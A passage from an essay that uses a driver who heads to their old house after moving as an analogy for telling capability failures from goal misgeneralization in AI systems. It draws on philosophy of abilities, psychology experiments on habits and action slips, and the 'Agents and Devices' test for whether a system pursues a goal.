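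However, the test must exclude help that supplies the missing knowledge. A passenger who knew the area could get the lost driver home by calling out each turn, far more quickly than the driver could learn the streets, but this wouldn't show that the driver had known the way. The directions give the lost driver new knowledge, whereas the reminder only repeats what the driver in case A already knows. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring capabilities between AI models, makes a similar distinction. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering the model can bring it out, and absent if the model would have to acquire it through training. In these terms, knowledge of the way to the new house is latent in case A and absent in case D.

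A reminder can also reveal both failures in the same driver. A driver who has moved house may head for the old one out of habit, but may also never have learned the way from work to the new one. After the passenger speaks, this driver turns round and gets lost.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on diagnosing the failures of AI models, turns the same idea into a measurement. A model's natural capability is how often it succeeds at a task unaided. Its intrinsic capability is how often it succeeds when researchers supply the correct results of the earlier steps that the task depends on:

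- natural capability = P(success)
- intrinsic capability = P(success | do(earlier steps correct))

The "do" means that the researchers set those steps themselves instead of waiting for the model to get them right. For the mover, the earlier step is having the new house in mind at the junction. Suppose the driver in case A gets home on 80% of evenings unaided and on 99% when someone mentions the destination just before the turn. The 19-point gap comes from evenings when the driver wasn't thinking of the new house, and bad driving or not knowing the way accounts for only the remaining 1 point. The lost driver might get home on 10% of evenings with or without the reminder.

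This identifies where the failure occurred but doesn't fully explain it. The driver also has to keep the destination in mind, and a driver who can't do that may lack a capability after all.

### Being able to and being able to tonight

Philosophers distinguish between general and specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player standing at the service line with a ball and racquet. This player has everything needed to serve, and so has the specific ability to serve. An equally trained player who is miles from a court, with no racquet, has only the general ability.

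The mover in case A clearly has the general ability to drive to the new house. It is less clear whether they have the specific ability when passing the junction, deep in thought. The car works and the road is open, so there is no external obstacle, but obstacles can also be psychological. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. This person would take one if they chose to, but they cannot choose to, so Lehrer concluded that they are unable to take one.

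Daydreaming is a much weaker obstacle than the one Lehrer's character faces. A few words from a passenger would end the daydream, but telling Lehrer's character that the sweets are only sugar would presumably not help. The driver seems closer to another of the encyclopedia's examples, a good golfer who misses an easy putt. We would still say that the golfer can make putts like that one.

Linguists and cognitive scientists would say that the golfer's competence is intact and only the performance failed. Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction in the 1960s to separate what speakers know about their language from what they manage to say when they are tired or distracted. A failed performance doesn't show that the competence is missing, and researchers who test AI models have adopted similar rules. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against reading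 one failed test item as a capability failure, since the cause may be ambiguous wording or random instability in the model's output. *The Master Key Hypothesis* defines a capability by an average:

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

Here q is a question from some range, p is one of several ways of asking it, M is the model, m scores the answer, and τ is a baseline that the average score must stay well above. The result must also hold when the wording changes slightly. Someone who had moved and went to the old house on 2 of the first 20 evenings would average 0.9, which is presumably high enough.

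An average is not much use on the first evening, when the driver has made only one trip home from work and got it wrong. The philosopher Romy Jaster avoids this problem by counting possible situations as well as actual ones. In a simplified version of Jaster's view, a person has an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. Much then depends on which situations are relevant. The driver would succeed in nearly all the drives home they might make over the coming year, but perhaps in far fewer of those they might make while daydreaming in the first week.

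That difference seems real. The philosopher Simon Kittle calls an ability global if a person can exercise it in a wide range of circumstances and local if the range is narrow. After five years, the mover can reach the old house while tired, talking or thinking about work. At first, the same person can reach the new house only while paying attention, so they have the ability, but it is still quite local.

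### Execution failure

Neither AI category describes the golfer's missed putt or case A very well. Both are execution failures, because each person had the skill and the right goal but still did the wrong thing. The golfer's aim was slightly off, while the mover's old routine took over at a junction.

Case A could be an execution failure and still be goal misgeneralization. Both kinds of failure require the skill to be present, so both pass the reminder test or something like it. Gopher, the language model that asked "What's 6?", would probably have stopped asking if its prompt had included one example with no unknowns. But that example would have given Gopher new evidence about what the user wanted, whereas the passenger tells the mover nothing new.

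An execution failure and a capability failure exclude each other, at least for the same skill. So anyone who calls case A a capability failure has to identify a skill the driver lacked.

### The argument that the driver lacked control

If the driver lacked a capability, it was most likely control over their own routines. To reach the new house in the first week, the driver has to keep the intention active for perhaps twenty minutes and then stop a well-practised routine at the right moment. People vary in how well they do these things, and everyone has limits. If the driver's control was too weak at the junction, the driver lacked a capability needed to reach the new house.

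The philosopher Randolph Clarke makes a general point about abilities that supports this. If something would prevent a person from acting even if they tried, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to them, then it is not up to them whether they exercise their capacity, even if the capacity is intact. Drivers rarely choose when their attention wanders, and they usually find out only afterwards.

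There is good evidence that this kind of control is limited. In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (2012), Duncan, Schramm and colleagues gave 88 people two tasks, each with five rules about which keys to press for which pictures. Participants had to answer questions about every rule correctly before starting. Even so, in 28% of cases a participant followed a rule on fewer than a quarter of the pictures it applied to. In 65% of those cases, the participant could still state the rule correctly at the end.

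People with lower scores on a test of fluid intelligence, which measures reasoning about unfamiliar problems, did worse at following the rules (r = 0.57). Excluding the rules that people had forgotten left the correlation unchanged. Earlier experiments by Duncan's group also found that people neglect a rule more often when the instructions contain more rules, even if they know they won't need the others. These results suggest that people hold instructions in a store with limited room, where an instruction can fail to control behaviour even though the person remembers it.

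The people Duncan and colleagues studied had just learned ten complicated rules, and they neglected a rule through most of a task. The mover, by contrast, has one simple instruction and usually follows it. Someone who knew the new address but drove to the old house almost every evening would be a closer match, and it would be much more natural to say that this person lacked a capability.

Roca, García and colleagues (2018) studied a situation closer to the mover's in *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour*. They read lists of digits and letters to 101 healthy people, who had to repeat them according to a rule that changed from task to task. Some lists had the same right answer under the current rule and the previous one. For example, people who had repeated digits forwards in the previous task might now have to repeat 2-8-8-2 backwards. Participants made more mistakes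 on the list that followed one of these ambiguous lists than on ordinary lists (p = .038). Roca and colleagues think the ambiguous list had reactivated the old rule. The road out of the office car park might likewise reactivate a driver's old route, since it is the right road for both houses.

The kind of list made a difference only when lists had four items. With two items, people made few mistakes of any kind, as we would expect if the errors depend on how much else the person is holding in mind. However, the mistakes were not always a return to the old rule, so some may have been general confusion rather than capture errors.

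One person in the same paper did return to the old rule. A 70-year-old lawyer with no reported cognitive problems spent a minute listing words that began with "p", and then had to name animals beginning with any letter. After about half a minute she happened to name an animal beginning with "p", and then listed "p" words that were not animals.

### Disrupting control from outside

If slips come from weak control, weakening control should produce more of them. Bogdanov, Timmermann and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Causal role of the inferolateral prefrontal cortex*. They aimed magnetic pulses at the right inferolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the side of the front of the brain that may help determine whether goals or habits control behaviour. Of their 65 participants, 17 received a pattern of pulses that inhibits the area, 16 a pattern that excites it, 16 a sham pattern that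 should have no effect, and 16 no stimulation.

Participants then learned a game in which each closed box showed a picture of a fruit. Pressing the correct one of two keys opened the box, revealed another fruit and earned points. By the end of training, all the groups chose the correct key about 87% of the time. The researchers then began each round by crossing out two of the fruits that could be inside. Participants had to keep pressing for the other fruits, but not press if the box would contain a crossed-out one. Pressing for a crossed-out fruit lost them points and counted as a slip.

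The inhibited group made about twice as many slips as the other groups (F(3,61) = 3.547, p = .020). If stimulation made no difference, group differences this large would arise about 2% of the time. The effect was statistically significant on the standard trials, where the box contained a fruit that appeared nowhere else in the game (F(3,61) = 4.880, p = .004), but not on the two other kinds of trial.

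In a questionnaire after the game, the inhibited participants knew which fruits and keys went together about as well as the other groups did, and adjusting for this knowledge did not remove the effect. When people in any group slipped, they pressed the key that used to be correct at least 83% of the time, so they were carrying out the old response accurately, much as the mover makes every turn to the old house.

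Bogdanov and colleagues reject the simplest explanation, that the pulses weakened people's ability to hold back a response. That should have caused extra slips on every kind of trial, especially those with the best-learned responses, but the pulses didn't have this effect. They suggest instead that the inhibited area could no longer turn down the habit system when goals should have guided behavior. The review *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* describes a related proposal about why some people are worse at stopping automatic responses. These people may stop perfectly well once the relevant goal is active, but be worse at keeping it active. If the mover is like this, they were able to stop the habitual response but didn't use that ability.

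The experiment has some weaknesses. People received the stimulation before they learned the responses, so it may have changed their learning as well as their later control. Bogdanov and colleagues first tested 48 people and added 17 after reviewers questioned the sample size, although the main effects were already significant in the first 48. Also, people in the game had to do nothing, whereas the mover has to take a different turn.

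Still, the result supports the capability argument. Temporarily inhibiting one part of the brain doubled the slips but left knowledge and skill intact. However, participants who received no inhibitory pulses also slipped. A loss of control can cause some slips without causing all of them.

### Attention fades before the error

*The P300 as a Marker of Waning Attention and Error Propensity* (Datta, Cusack and colleagues, 2008) used no brain stimulation, so it gives a better idea of what happens in an ordinary lapse. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 25 volunteers during a deliberately dull task. Digits appeared at a steady pace, and the volunteers had to press a button for every digit except 3. They wrongly pressed for 41% of the 3s.

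The researchers looked at the P300, a positive wave about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus that tends to be larger when people pay more attention to it. They measured the wave for the digit just before each 3, when the volunteer couldn't know what was coming. They divided it by an earlier wave to remove differences between people, such as skull thickness. The average ratio was 0.92 before an error and 1.28 before a correct response (t(24) = 3.63, p < .001), so attention had apparently begun to fade before the 3 appeared. The difference was clear at only one of the three places on the scalp where they measured the wave.

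These results can support either side. The same volunteers, with the same instructions, held back correctly for 59% of the 3s. They evidently could do it, but whether they did varied from moment to moment, as expected of an execution failure. People also differed in how often they erred. Those with smaller waves across the whole task made more errors (r = −0.46), and the half with the lower ratios pressed wrongly for 47% of the 3s, compared with 32.5% for the other half. Some people therefore seem to have less of this capacity than others, but they don't lack it, since even the volunteers with the smallest waves held back about half the time.

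### If every lapse were a missing capability

The argument from limited control can prove too much. If failing to apply the right goal at the right moment shows that a person lacks the capability to do so, then every failure is a capability failure. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin would lack the capability to use the coin to guide its movement, and Gopher would lack the capability to detect that no questions were needed. No system could then meet the capability condition that Shah and colleagues set.

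Their lists of capabilities avoid this problem. The language model's list includes asking the user questions and doing arithmetic, and the tree-chopping agent's includes chopping trees at a given speed. Neither list includes choosing the right moment to use these skills. We can distinguish capabilities from goals only if we leave something out of the capabilities in this way.

Defenders of the argument can answer that we can measure control separately, without inferring it from the slip. Datta and colleagues raise the same issue about their own field. Psychologists had explained errors on the digit task by poor attention, but their main evidence of poor attention was the errors themselves. A brain wave that changes before the error avoids this circularity by providing separate evidence.

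This is a fair answer, and it suggests that a lapse should count as a missing capability only if something other than the lapse shows that the person could not have done better. The reminder is one such check. A healthy driver needs to hear it only once, but patients with major damage to the frontal lobes may understand and repeat an instruction and still not follow it. One wrong drive by a healthy person on a busy evening isn't enough to show a missing capability. If someone heard the reminder, agreed with it and still repeatedly took the old turning, it would be right to say that they lacked a capability.

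How much control a person needs also depends on the goal. Getting home tonight does not require perfect attention, because a driver who goes wrong can turn round. The bus driver in Wales had to remember every time that he was driving a double-decker, because one lapse could kill people. Nobody is reliable enough to do that by attention alone, so there is a much stronger argument that his task required a capability people don't have.

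### Driving, route choice and supervision

Datta and colleagues describe an influential theory that Norman developed with the psychologist Tim Shallice. In this theory, a separate process called supervisory attention intervenes when the most strongly triggered routine doesn't suit the person's goal. We can therefore ask at three levels whether the mover lacked a capability.

| Level | Case A: drives to the old house | Case D: gets lost |
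|---|---|---|
| Driving the car | Skill intact | Skill intact |
| Choosing the route | Knows the way but doesn't use it | Doesn't know the way |
| Supervising the routine | Lapses at the junction | Works normally |

In case D the driver lacked a capability, because the only thing missing was knowledge of the streets. In case A, neither the driving nor the route points to a capability failure, as long as the mover has learned the route. The only serious argument for one is at the level of supervision. But a healthy driver who needs just one reminder has the capability to supervise and failed to use it, so case A meets the requirement of retained capability.

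That verdict applies to the whole person, not to the routine by itself. A passenger's remark can make the driver abandon the routine, but redirecting the routine to the new house takes weeks of practice, perhaps about as long as learning the old route did. So by the test from Shah and colleagues, the routine is not capable of reaching the new house.

This makes it hard to call case A goal misgeneralization. The routine is the part of the driver that learned only in situations where the two goals agreed, and it lacks the capability to reach the new house. The whole person has that capability but already knows that the two goals now differ. A single system can meet both requirements only if we treat the whole person as that system and accept that a person can generalize correctly in thought and then fail to do so in action.

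## Whether the habit has a goal, an outdated belief or neither

The drive to the old house easily counts as pursuing another goal by the behavioural standard, since it looks just like the drive of someone who wanted to get there. But describing the driver as having that goal would explain much more if something in the driver corresponded to it, and psychologists disagree about whether anything does.

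### Three explanations of one wrong turn

Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, argue that habits always serve some goal. They point out that habits do change when an action stops being rewarded, but slowly, because people rarely attend to the consequences of routine actions. If a habit persists after its original goal is gone, it has probably become attached to a different one. Their example is a professor who heads for the usual door of the office building despite knowing it is closed for renovation. On this view, a leftover goal of using the old entrance has overridden the goal of using the new one. Similarly, the mover would still have some goal of reaching the old house, or at least of making the familiar drive. Case A would then closely resemble CoinRun, with intact skills serving a second goal that used to coincide with the intended one.

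Another explanation is that the driver has the right goal but acts on an outdated belief. The driver wants only to get home, but at the junction remembers the left turn as the way there, which it used to be. The psychologist Eike Buabang is among those who defend this explanation. It makes the slip look oddly like one of Norman's mistakes, since the driver is carrying out a plan that would work if the belief were true. The difference is that the driver also knows the correct turn, and would name it if asked a minute later. In the maze, the equivalent would be a mouse that wants cheese but has briefly misremembered where the cheese is.

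Wendy Wood, Asaf Mazar and David Neal, in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, think a habit needs neither a goal nor a belief. When people repeat a rewarded action in a stable setting, their memory gradually links the setting to the action. Later the setting brings the action to mind directly, and people tend to do it unless they have both a reason and an opportunity to stop. This stimulus-response habit can still be useful. Someone who reaches for a seatbelt out of habit is safer even if they weren't thinking about safety, and the mover's routine was useful until the day of the move. According to this explanation, "reach the old house" only describes where the mover's turns lead and isn't a goal of the habit.

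The cue explanation accounts well for why the habit in case A survives the move. Moving house usually weakens habits because it takes away their cues. But Wendy Wood and colleagues describe students who changed universities and kept up their exercise habits, whatever their intentions, as long as they exercised in a similar setting, such as an indoor track at both places. Similarly, a driver who has moved house but not changed jobs still meets all the cues for the first part of the old route.

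### The fruit game

Experiments on this question grew out of work with rats. In 1985 the psychologist Anthony Dickinson reported that rats trained for a long time to press a lever for food kept pressing it after the food had lost its value to them. In this procedure, called outcome devaluation, researchers infer that an action did not depend on its outcome's value if the action continues after the outcome is no longer worth having.

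The best-known human version is the slips-of-action task, the fruit game that Bogdanov and colleagues combined with magnetic stimulation. Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018), in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, had people play it in a brain scanner. They tested 34 people and analysed data from 23. Most of the others dropped out because of scanner problems, one fell asleep, and two misunderstood the task.

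In training, players again learned which key opened each box and which fruit was inside. An orange on the front might mean a pear inside. Players learned six such pairs over 144 trials and earned more points for faster correct presses. By the last block, the median player got every box right.

Before each block of the test, players saw the six inside fruits for five seconds, two of them marked with a red cross, and had to pick out those two before continuing. Then the boxes appeared one at a time, for 1.5 seconds each. If the coconut had a cross, a player who saw grapes on a box had to remember that the coconut was inside and not press a key. Pressing one counted as a slip. The game gave no feedback during the test.

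Of the 216 test trials, 72 had a crossed-out fruit inside the box. The median player slipped on 5 of these, or about 7%, though individual counts ranged from 1 to 47. Afterwards, outside the scanner, the researchers tested what players knew about the links between boxes, keys and fruits, and the median score was 100%.

So ignorance can't explain most of these slips. The players resemble the mover, who could give the new address to anyone who asked. But they took the knowledge test later and without the time limit, so it can't show what they had in mind when they pressed. A player who slipped on the grapes but scored 100% afterwards may have thought of the coconut and pressed anyway. Or they may have thought of the coconut but forgotten the cross, wrongly remembered a pear, or not thought of any fruit.

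Players took longer to press when they slipped than when they correctly pressed for a fruit that was still worth points (t(22) = 3.06, p = .006). If a slip were just a fast habit finishing before slower thinking had begun, we would expect it to be at least as quick as a correct press. The delay is a small clue that some information about the crossed-out fruit was already affecting players before they pressed, but it doesn't show which information.

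The scans fit the idea of a conflict between two processes. Areas that other research links to conflict and self-restraint were more active when the box held a crossed-out fruit. People whose premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, was more active during training later made more slips. But Watson and colleagues could compare slips with correct presses in only 16 people, because the rest had made too few slips. They also did not find the activity they had expected in the putamen, which is linked to habits, or in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is linked to goals.

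### Whether the fruit was ever the goal

A more basic problem with the fruit game is that every fruit was worth points during training, so players could score perfectly by learning "grapes, right key" without caring about coconuts. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* raises this objection and introduces a version in which only half of the outcomes are worth having during training. If coconuts were never a player's goal, continuing to press after coconuts lose their value doesn't show that the pressing has no goal.

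De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Kicking the habit*, turned this into a general rule. A test for habits is valid only if it is sensitive enough and changes an outcome that might control the behaviour. In three studies, they reversed which keys earned points. Once players learned this, they switched keys without much trouble, even on items designed to produce strong habits, which suggests that they had been pressing for points all along.

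Wendy Wood and colleagues then obtained the unreported reaction times from these studies. Players were slower on the items designed to produce habits. In the statistical model, the gap was about 207 milliseconds at the start and shrank by nearly 6 milliseconds with each trial, so it had almost gone by the last of the 36 trials. Wood and colleagues concluded that the old response still came to mind and that players had to suppress it. In *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* (2023), De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues called this reanalysis misleading and reported that a finer-grained analysis of the same data supports explanations based on goals.

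Even if the slowing is real, goals and beliefs could still have played a part. A player would also be slow if they first remembered that the left key earns points here and then corrected that memory.

The residual-goal explanation is hard to test. Wendy Wood and colleagues describe an experiment in which cinema-goers who usually ate popcorn kept eating it when it was stale, although they said they disliked it. People with weaker habits ate less stale popcorn than fresh. When the researchers moved the experiment to a meeting room and showed music videos, people with strong habits also ate less of the stale popcorn. The habit therefore seems to depend on being in the cinema rather than on wanting popcorn. De Houwer suggested in reply that eating popcorn might be part of what regular cinema-goers value about the outing. Wood and colleagues answer that however many goals an experiment rules out,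 someone can propose another afterwards, so the claim that all habits have goals can never be disproved.

Hommel (2019), in *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control*, thinks the extra goals are real. A person may like popcorn for its smell, its crunch, the company of others eating it or the way it passes the time, and being full removes few of these attractions. This is plausible for popcorn, but the residual-goal explanation is testable only if its supporters name the goal in advance and predict something from it.

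People who drive to their old house by mistake after moving could help show whether the habit has a goal. Some people are sorry to leave their old house, while others move to get away from a damp flat or a noisy neighbour. If a leftover goal of reaching the old house causes the slip, people who were glad to leave should slip less often than people who miss the place, provided both groups had driven there equally often. If the road triggers the turn directly, their feelings about the house should make little difference.

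### Asking people what they expected

*Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes a 2019 experiment by Hardwick and colleagues that gave researchers a more reliable way to produce slips. One group practised pressing four keys in response to four stimuli for 4,000 trials over four days, while another practised for about 40 trials. Both groups then learned that two of the responses had swapped. When participants had very little time to respond, the group with more practice went back to the old keys more often. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ.

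The swap resembles case A more closely than the fruit game does, because it calls for a different response instead of none.

Buabang and other supporters of the belief explanation repeated the experiment and found the same slips. They then ran two more experiments in which they also measured, under time pressure, which outcome people expected. People got the outcome wrong as well as the response, particularly when they had the least time. We would expect this if an old belief comes to mind first and the correction arrives a fraction of a second later. If asked while turning, a driver in this state would say that the left turn leads home.

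Critics who favour stimulus-response habits reanalysed the results and found that participants had given well-practised responses correctly while reporting the wrong outcome. This is hard to explain if the expected outcome selects the response, because a wrong expectation should then usually produce a wrong response. Something else seems to have selected the correct responses, and the obvious candidate is a direct link from the stimulus.

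The critics also objected to how the original researchers had interpreted their mediation analyses. A mediation analysis divides the effect of one thing on another into a part that passes through some intermediate step and a part that doesn't. In a simple linear model, this is

c = ab + c′

where c is the total effect of the stimulus on the response, a is the effect of the stimulus on the expectation, b is the effect of the expectation on the response, and c′ is whatever effect of the stimulus remains. Showing that ab is above zero supports the belief explanation, but a stimulus-response habit would appear in c′, and the critics say that the original researchers overlooked it. Both parts can be above zero at once. Expectations might then contribute to some slips without being necessary for all of them.

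The reanalysis is the best evidence so far against a purely belief-based explanation. It isn't conclusive, because someone in a hurry might expect the right outcome and still report the wrong one.

### Whether practice produces more slips

If slips come from links that strengthen with repetition, more practice should produce more slips. For years the main human evidence was a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, in which people pressed keys to earn two snacks and then ate one until they no longer wanted it. After one day of training, people pressed less for that snack, but after three days of training they kept pressing for it.

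Three later attempts to repeat this result failed. In two of them, many people kept pressing after a single day of training, and the researchers suggested that the task creates habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with money, so that one outcome now meant a loss, and trained 55 people for one day and 52 for three. Extra training made no difference, and most people stopped pressing for the losing outcome. Those who continued tended to be people for whom the devaluation had worked less well or who had misunderstood the instructions. Data from the two earlier studies showed a similar link between continued pressing and ineffective devaluation.

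Katie Wood and Chris Mitchell tested both value and practice in *Action Slips* (2025). They used a task from *Action Slips in Food Choices*, in which people learn to move a joystick one way for jellybeans when the screen is green and the other way for Pringles when it is blue. In the test, a picture shows which food to earn, and the screen colour only signals when to move. In the earlier study, people made more errors when the colour was the one paired with the other food.

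In the new version, both foods appeared with a cross through the one that earned nothing. Among the 62 people analysed, the extra errors were no longer statistically significant (p = .078). This is only weak evidence that the effect had gone, because the data were only about twice as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Wood and Mitchell had also excluded 21 people who scored below 80%, in case they had misunderstood. That was sensible, but it would also have excluded anyone who understood the task and slipped constantly.

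They then returned to the original test and gave one group 240 training trials and another 24, with 66 people in each group after exclusions. Both groups made extra errors when the colour conflicted with the food, and they did not differ reliably. A habit that needs long practice shouldn't appear after 24 trials, unless the task is so easy that 24 are enough.

Practice does make slips more common in some tasks. In *Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning* (2025), people learned sequences of movements and slipped more often as each session went on, and more often in the second session than in the first. A drive home is also a long sequence, so this result may be more relevant to the mover than results from single key presses.

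### Goals that set up habits

Hommel argues that nearly every action is both intentional and automatic, because a goal prepares a person to respond in certain ways and the responses then compete automatically. He therefore rejects the choice between goals and habits.

His evidence includes errors in the Stroop task, where people have to report the ink colour of a word, even if the word names another colour. When people answer by pressing keys, they sometimes press the key for the colour the word names. They very rarely read the word aloud, although reading is the stronger habit, so even their errors follow the instruction to press keys.

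The mover's error is similar. A driver who means to go home ends up at a former home, even though the same car has also taken them to the supermarket, the dentist and the airport. Hommel could say that the intention to go home selected a set of routines, and the old one ran because it was fast and easy. This fits Norman's theory, in which an intention activates the routines below it. Defenders of stimulus-response habits can reply that the driver took the old route only because it was the most practised. William James's walk in Paris gives this reply some support, since he doesn't seem to have set out for home.

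If Hommel is right, the driver was trying to get home and had no rival goal of reaching the old house. A preference for the easy option helped select the wrong way of getting home.

### From fruit to front doors

It is unclear how much any of these tasks reveals about everyday slips. Linnebank and colleagues gave the fruit game to 38 of the people whose key covers they had switched. Performance in the game was essentially unrelated to the extra time, effort and mistakes at the front door (ρ = .12), but people who did worse in the game reported a larger increase in attention to their keys after the switch (ρ = −.39, p = .016). The researchers suggest that the game mainly measures how well people pursue goals, because its training is too short to build strong habits.

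Small changes to the game also affect the error rate. Linnebank and colleagues allowed one second per box, and people pressed for about 31% of the crossed-out fruits, far more than in the scanner study. They pressed on 18% of trials even in a control test that crossed out the fruits on the front of the boxes, so that nobody had to remember what was inside. Some of the errors therefore probably came from rushing or from forgetting which fruits were crossed out.

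Different tests of habit also give different results. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, gave two groups the same six days of training, with 1,440 trials in all. One group then had to withhold responses to a devalued outcome, and the other had to switch to new responses. Both had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare, but their results diverged, so a single score for "habit" may combine several different things.

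### What would decide between them

The three explanations make different predictions about the moment of the turn:

| Explanation | What the driver expects | What should reduce slips |
|---|---|---|
| Residual goal | To reach the old house | Making the old house less attractive |
| Outdated belief | To reach the current home | Correcting the belief just before the turn |
| Stimulus-response habit | Nothing in particular, or even the correct outcome of the turn | Changing the familiar cues |

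The most useful finding would be a slip that someone made while correctly expecting the action's outcome and not wanting it. If such slips were common, neither a leftover goal nor an outdated belief could be necessary for a slip. If they almost never happened, and changing people's expectations alone changed their responses, the belief explanation would be much stronger. The reanalysis found the reverse case, correct responses alongside wrong expectations.

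A driver would be hard to test, because asking "where does this turn lead?" is also a reminder. A laboratory experiment might remove the need to ask. Rafei and colleagues used pictures of faces and landscapes as outcomes. Brain scans can distinguish these fairly well, so a scan might show which outcome a person was anticipating before a slip.

A residual goal is currently the least supported explanation of case A, because nobody has shown that movers still want to reach their old houses. Under the other two explanations, the driver has the right goal. The drive therefore meets the requirement of another goal only in the behavioural sense, in which the goal describes what the driving achieved.

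## How to tell a destination from a memorized series of turns

When we call the old house the goal of the drive, we assume that the house explains the turns better than a simpler description would. A driver who wanted to reach the house would turn left at the garage, but so would a driver who had only learned to turn left there. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization includes a test for choosing between these descriptions, which we can apply to a drive.

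### Agents and devices

The test comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that we can explain the same system mechanically or as if it had beliefs and desires. The paper calls a system a device when we describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent when we describe it by what it tries to achieve. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

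To compare the two descriptions, an observer records a path τ, meaning the series of moves a system made and what it met on the way, and calculates two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

In the first formula, R is a possible goal, η_agt(R) is how likely the observer considered that goal beforehand, and p_agt(τ | R) is how likely the path would be if the system were pursuing it. The sum covers every goal the observer is considering. The second formula does the same for devices, where each d is a fixed rule for choosing moves.

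Langosco and colleagues say a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new situation and p_agt is greater than p_dev, on average, for the paths it takes there. An observer can then infer which goal the policy was probably pursuing by comparing η_agt(R) × p_agt(τ | R) across the possible goals R.

The definition does not require this last step, though it probably should. Orseau and colleagues found that their test still favoured the agent description when a system took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. So a driver who headed for the new house by a very roundabout route and ran out of petrol might meet both conditions without pursuing a wrong goal.

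### The test on a grid

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on four kinds of path across a 20-by-20 grid, which they generated by rule instead of training agents. In the first kind, the system took the shortest way to a goal in its usual square. In the second, which represented goal misgeneralization, the goal had moved but the system still took the shortest way to the old square. In the third, the system could follow only one fixed route. It started somewhere else and moved at random for 50 steps, unless it crossed the route, which it then followed to the end. In the fourth, the system took the shortest way to the goal wherever the goal was.

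The results are negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a more probable path:

| Kind of path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev |
|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 |
| Finds the goal anywhere | 10.5 | 30.5 |

For goal misgeneralization, the gap of 15.9 means that the path was roughly 8 million times more probable under the agent description than under the device description. For the capability failure, the device description fit the path slightly better, and the system's probability of being an agent was only 7% on the test.

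The value of p_dev depends on which devices the observer considers. A device on this grid responds only to the direction of its last move and the kind of square directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty square. It could follow a wall or run in circles, but it couldn't carry out "go straight for four squares, then turn left", because it can't count squares. The test therefore never compared a destination with a memorized series of turns. The mover in case A seems to belong in the second row, because they drove efficiently to where home used to be, but the test can't show whether they were heading for a destination or repeating memorized turns.

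The system in the capability failure row was the one that had memorized a route, and it looked like a device because it wandered for so long. If it had started at the beginning of its route, it would have gone straight to the goal, and the test would presumably have classed it as an agent.

### Six junctions and a closed road

An invented example makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose a town has 16 places where a driver might be going, and the route from the office to the old house passes six junctions, each with three ways on. A driver who is heading somewhere takes the right turn at each junction with probability 0.9. If the observer thinks all 16 destinations are equally likely, the old house contributes this much to p_agt:

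(1/16) × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.033

The other destinations add a little more, which we can ignore. A driver who turned at random would take the same route with probability

(1/3)⁶ ≈ 0.0014

The evidence favors the destination over random turning by about 24 to 1, but random turning is a weak alternative. Suppose the driver has instead learned a list of six turns and makes each one correctly with the same probability, 0.9. An observer who didn't know the list would have to average over all 729 possible lists, which would again give the route a probability of 0.0014. But someone who had watched the driver commute for a month would know the list, and would expect the usual route tonight with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. They would give it the same probability if they knew instead that the driver always steered for the old house. Watching more ordinary commutes would never show them which description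 was right.

Now suppose roadworks force the driver through three unpractised junctions, again with three ways on at each. A driver steering for the old house takes the right way at all three with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.729. The list has no entries for these junctions, so a driver who depends on it has to guess and gets all three right with probability (1/3)³ ≈ 0.037. If the observer was undecided before, three correct turns would make them about 95% sure that the driver was steering for the house.

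One wrong turn would remove nearly all the evidence. If the two wrong ways at a junction are equally likely, a driver steering for the house would make two particular correct turns and one particular wrong one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.041, which is about the same as for a driver who is guessing. The calculation also assumes that the driver chooses turns as well on unfamiliar streets as on the daily commute, but the driver may be worse on unfamiliar streets.

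Careful driving shows that the driver has skill, but not that the old house guides the turns. A driver following a memorized list would brake for pedestrians and stay in lane just as carefully as one steering for the house. Careful driving therefore multiplies the probability of the observed trip under each explanation by the same factor, which cancels out when the two are compared. It would favour a destination only if the alternative were a device that couldn't drive.

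### The observer's choices

Orseau and colleagues say that their probability is subjective and depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge. They also describe an ideal version that covers every rule a computer could follow and gives more weight to shorter ones. It would include memorized lists of turns, but it does not account for limits on computation.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to decide in advance how likely each goal is, and that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large or complex environments. They calculated the two probabilities only for the simple grid. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, giving systems made up of several agents as an example. A driver whose intention and routine conflict might be hard to classify as either for a similar reason.

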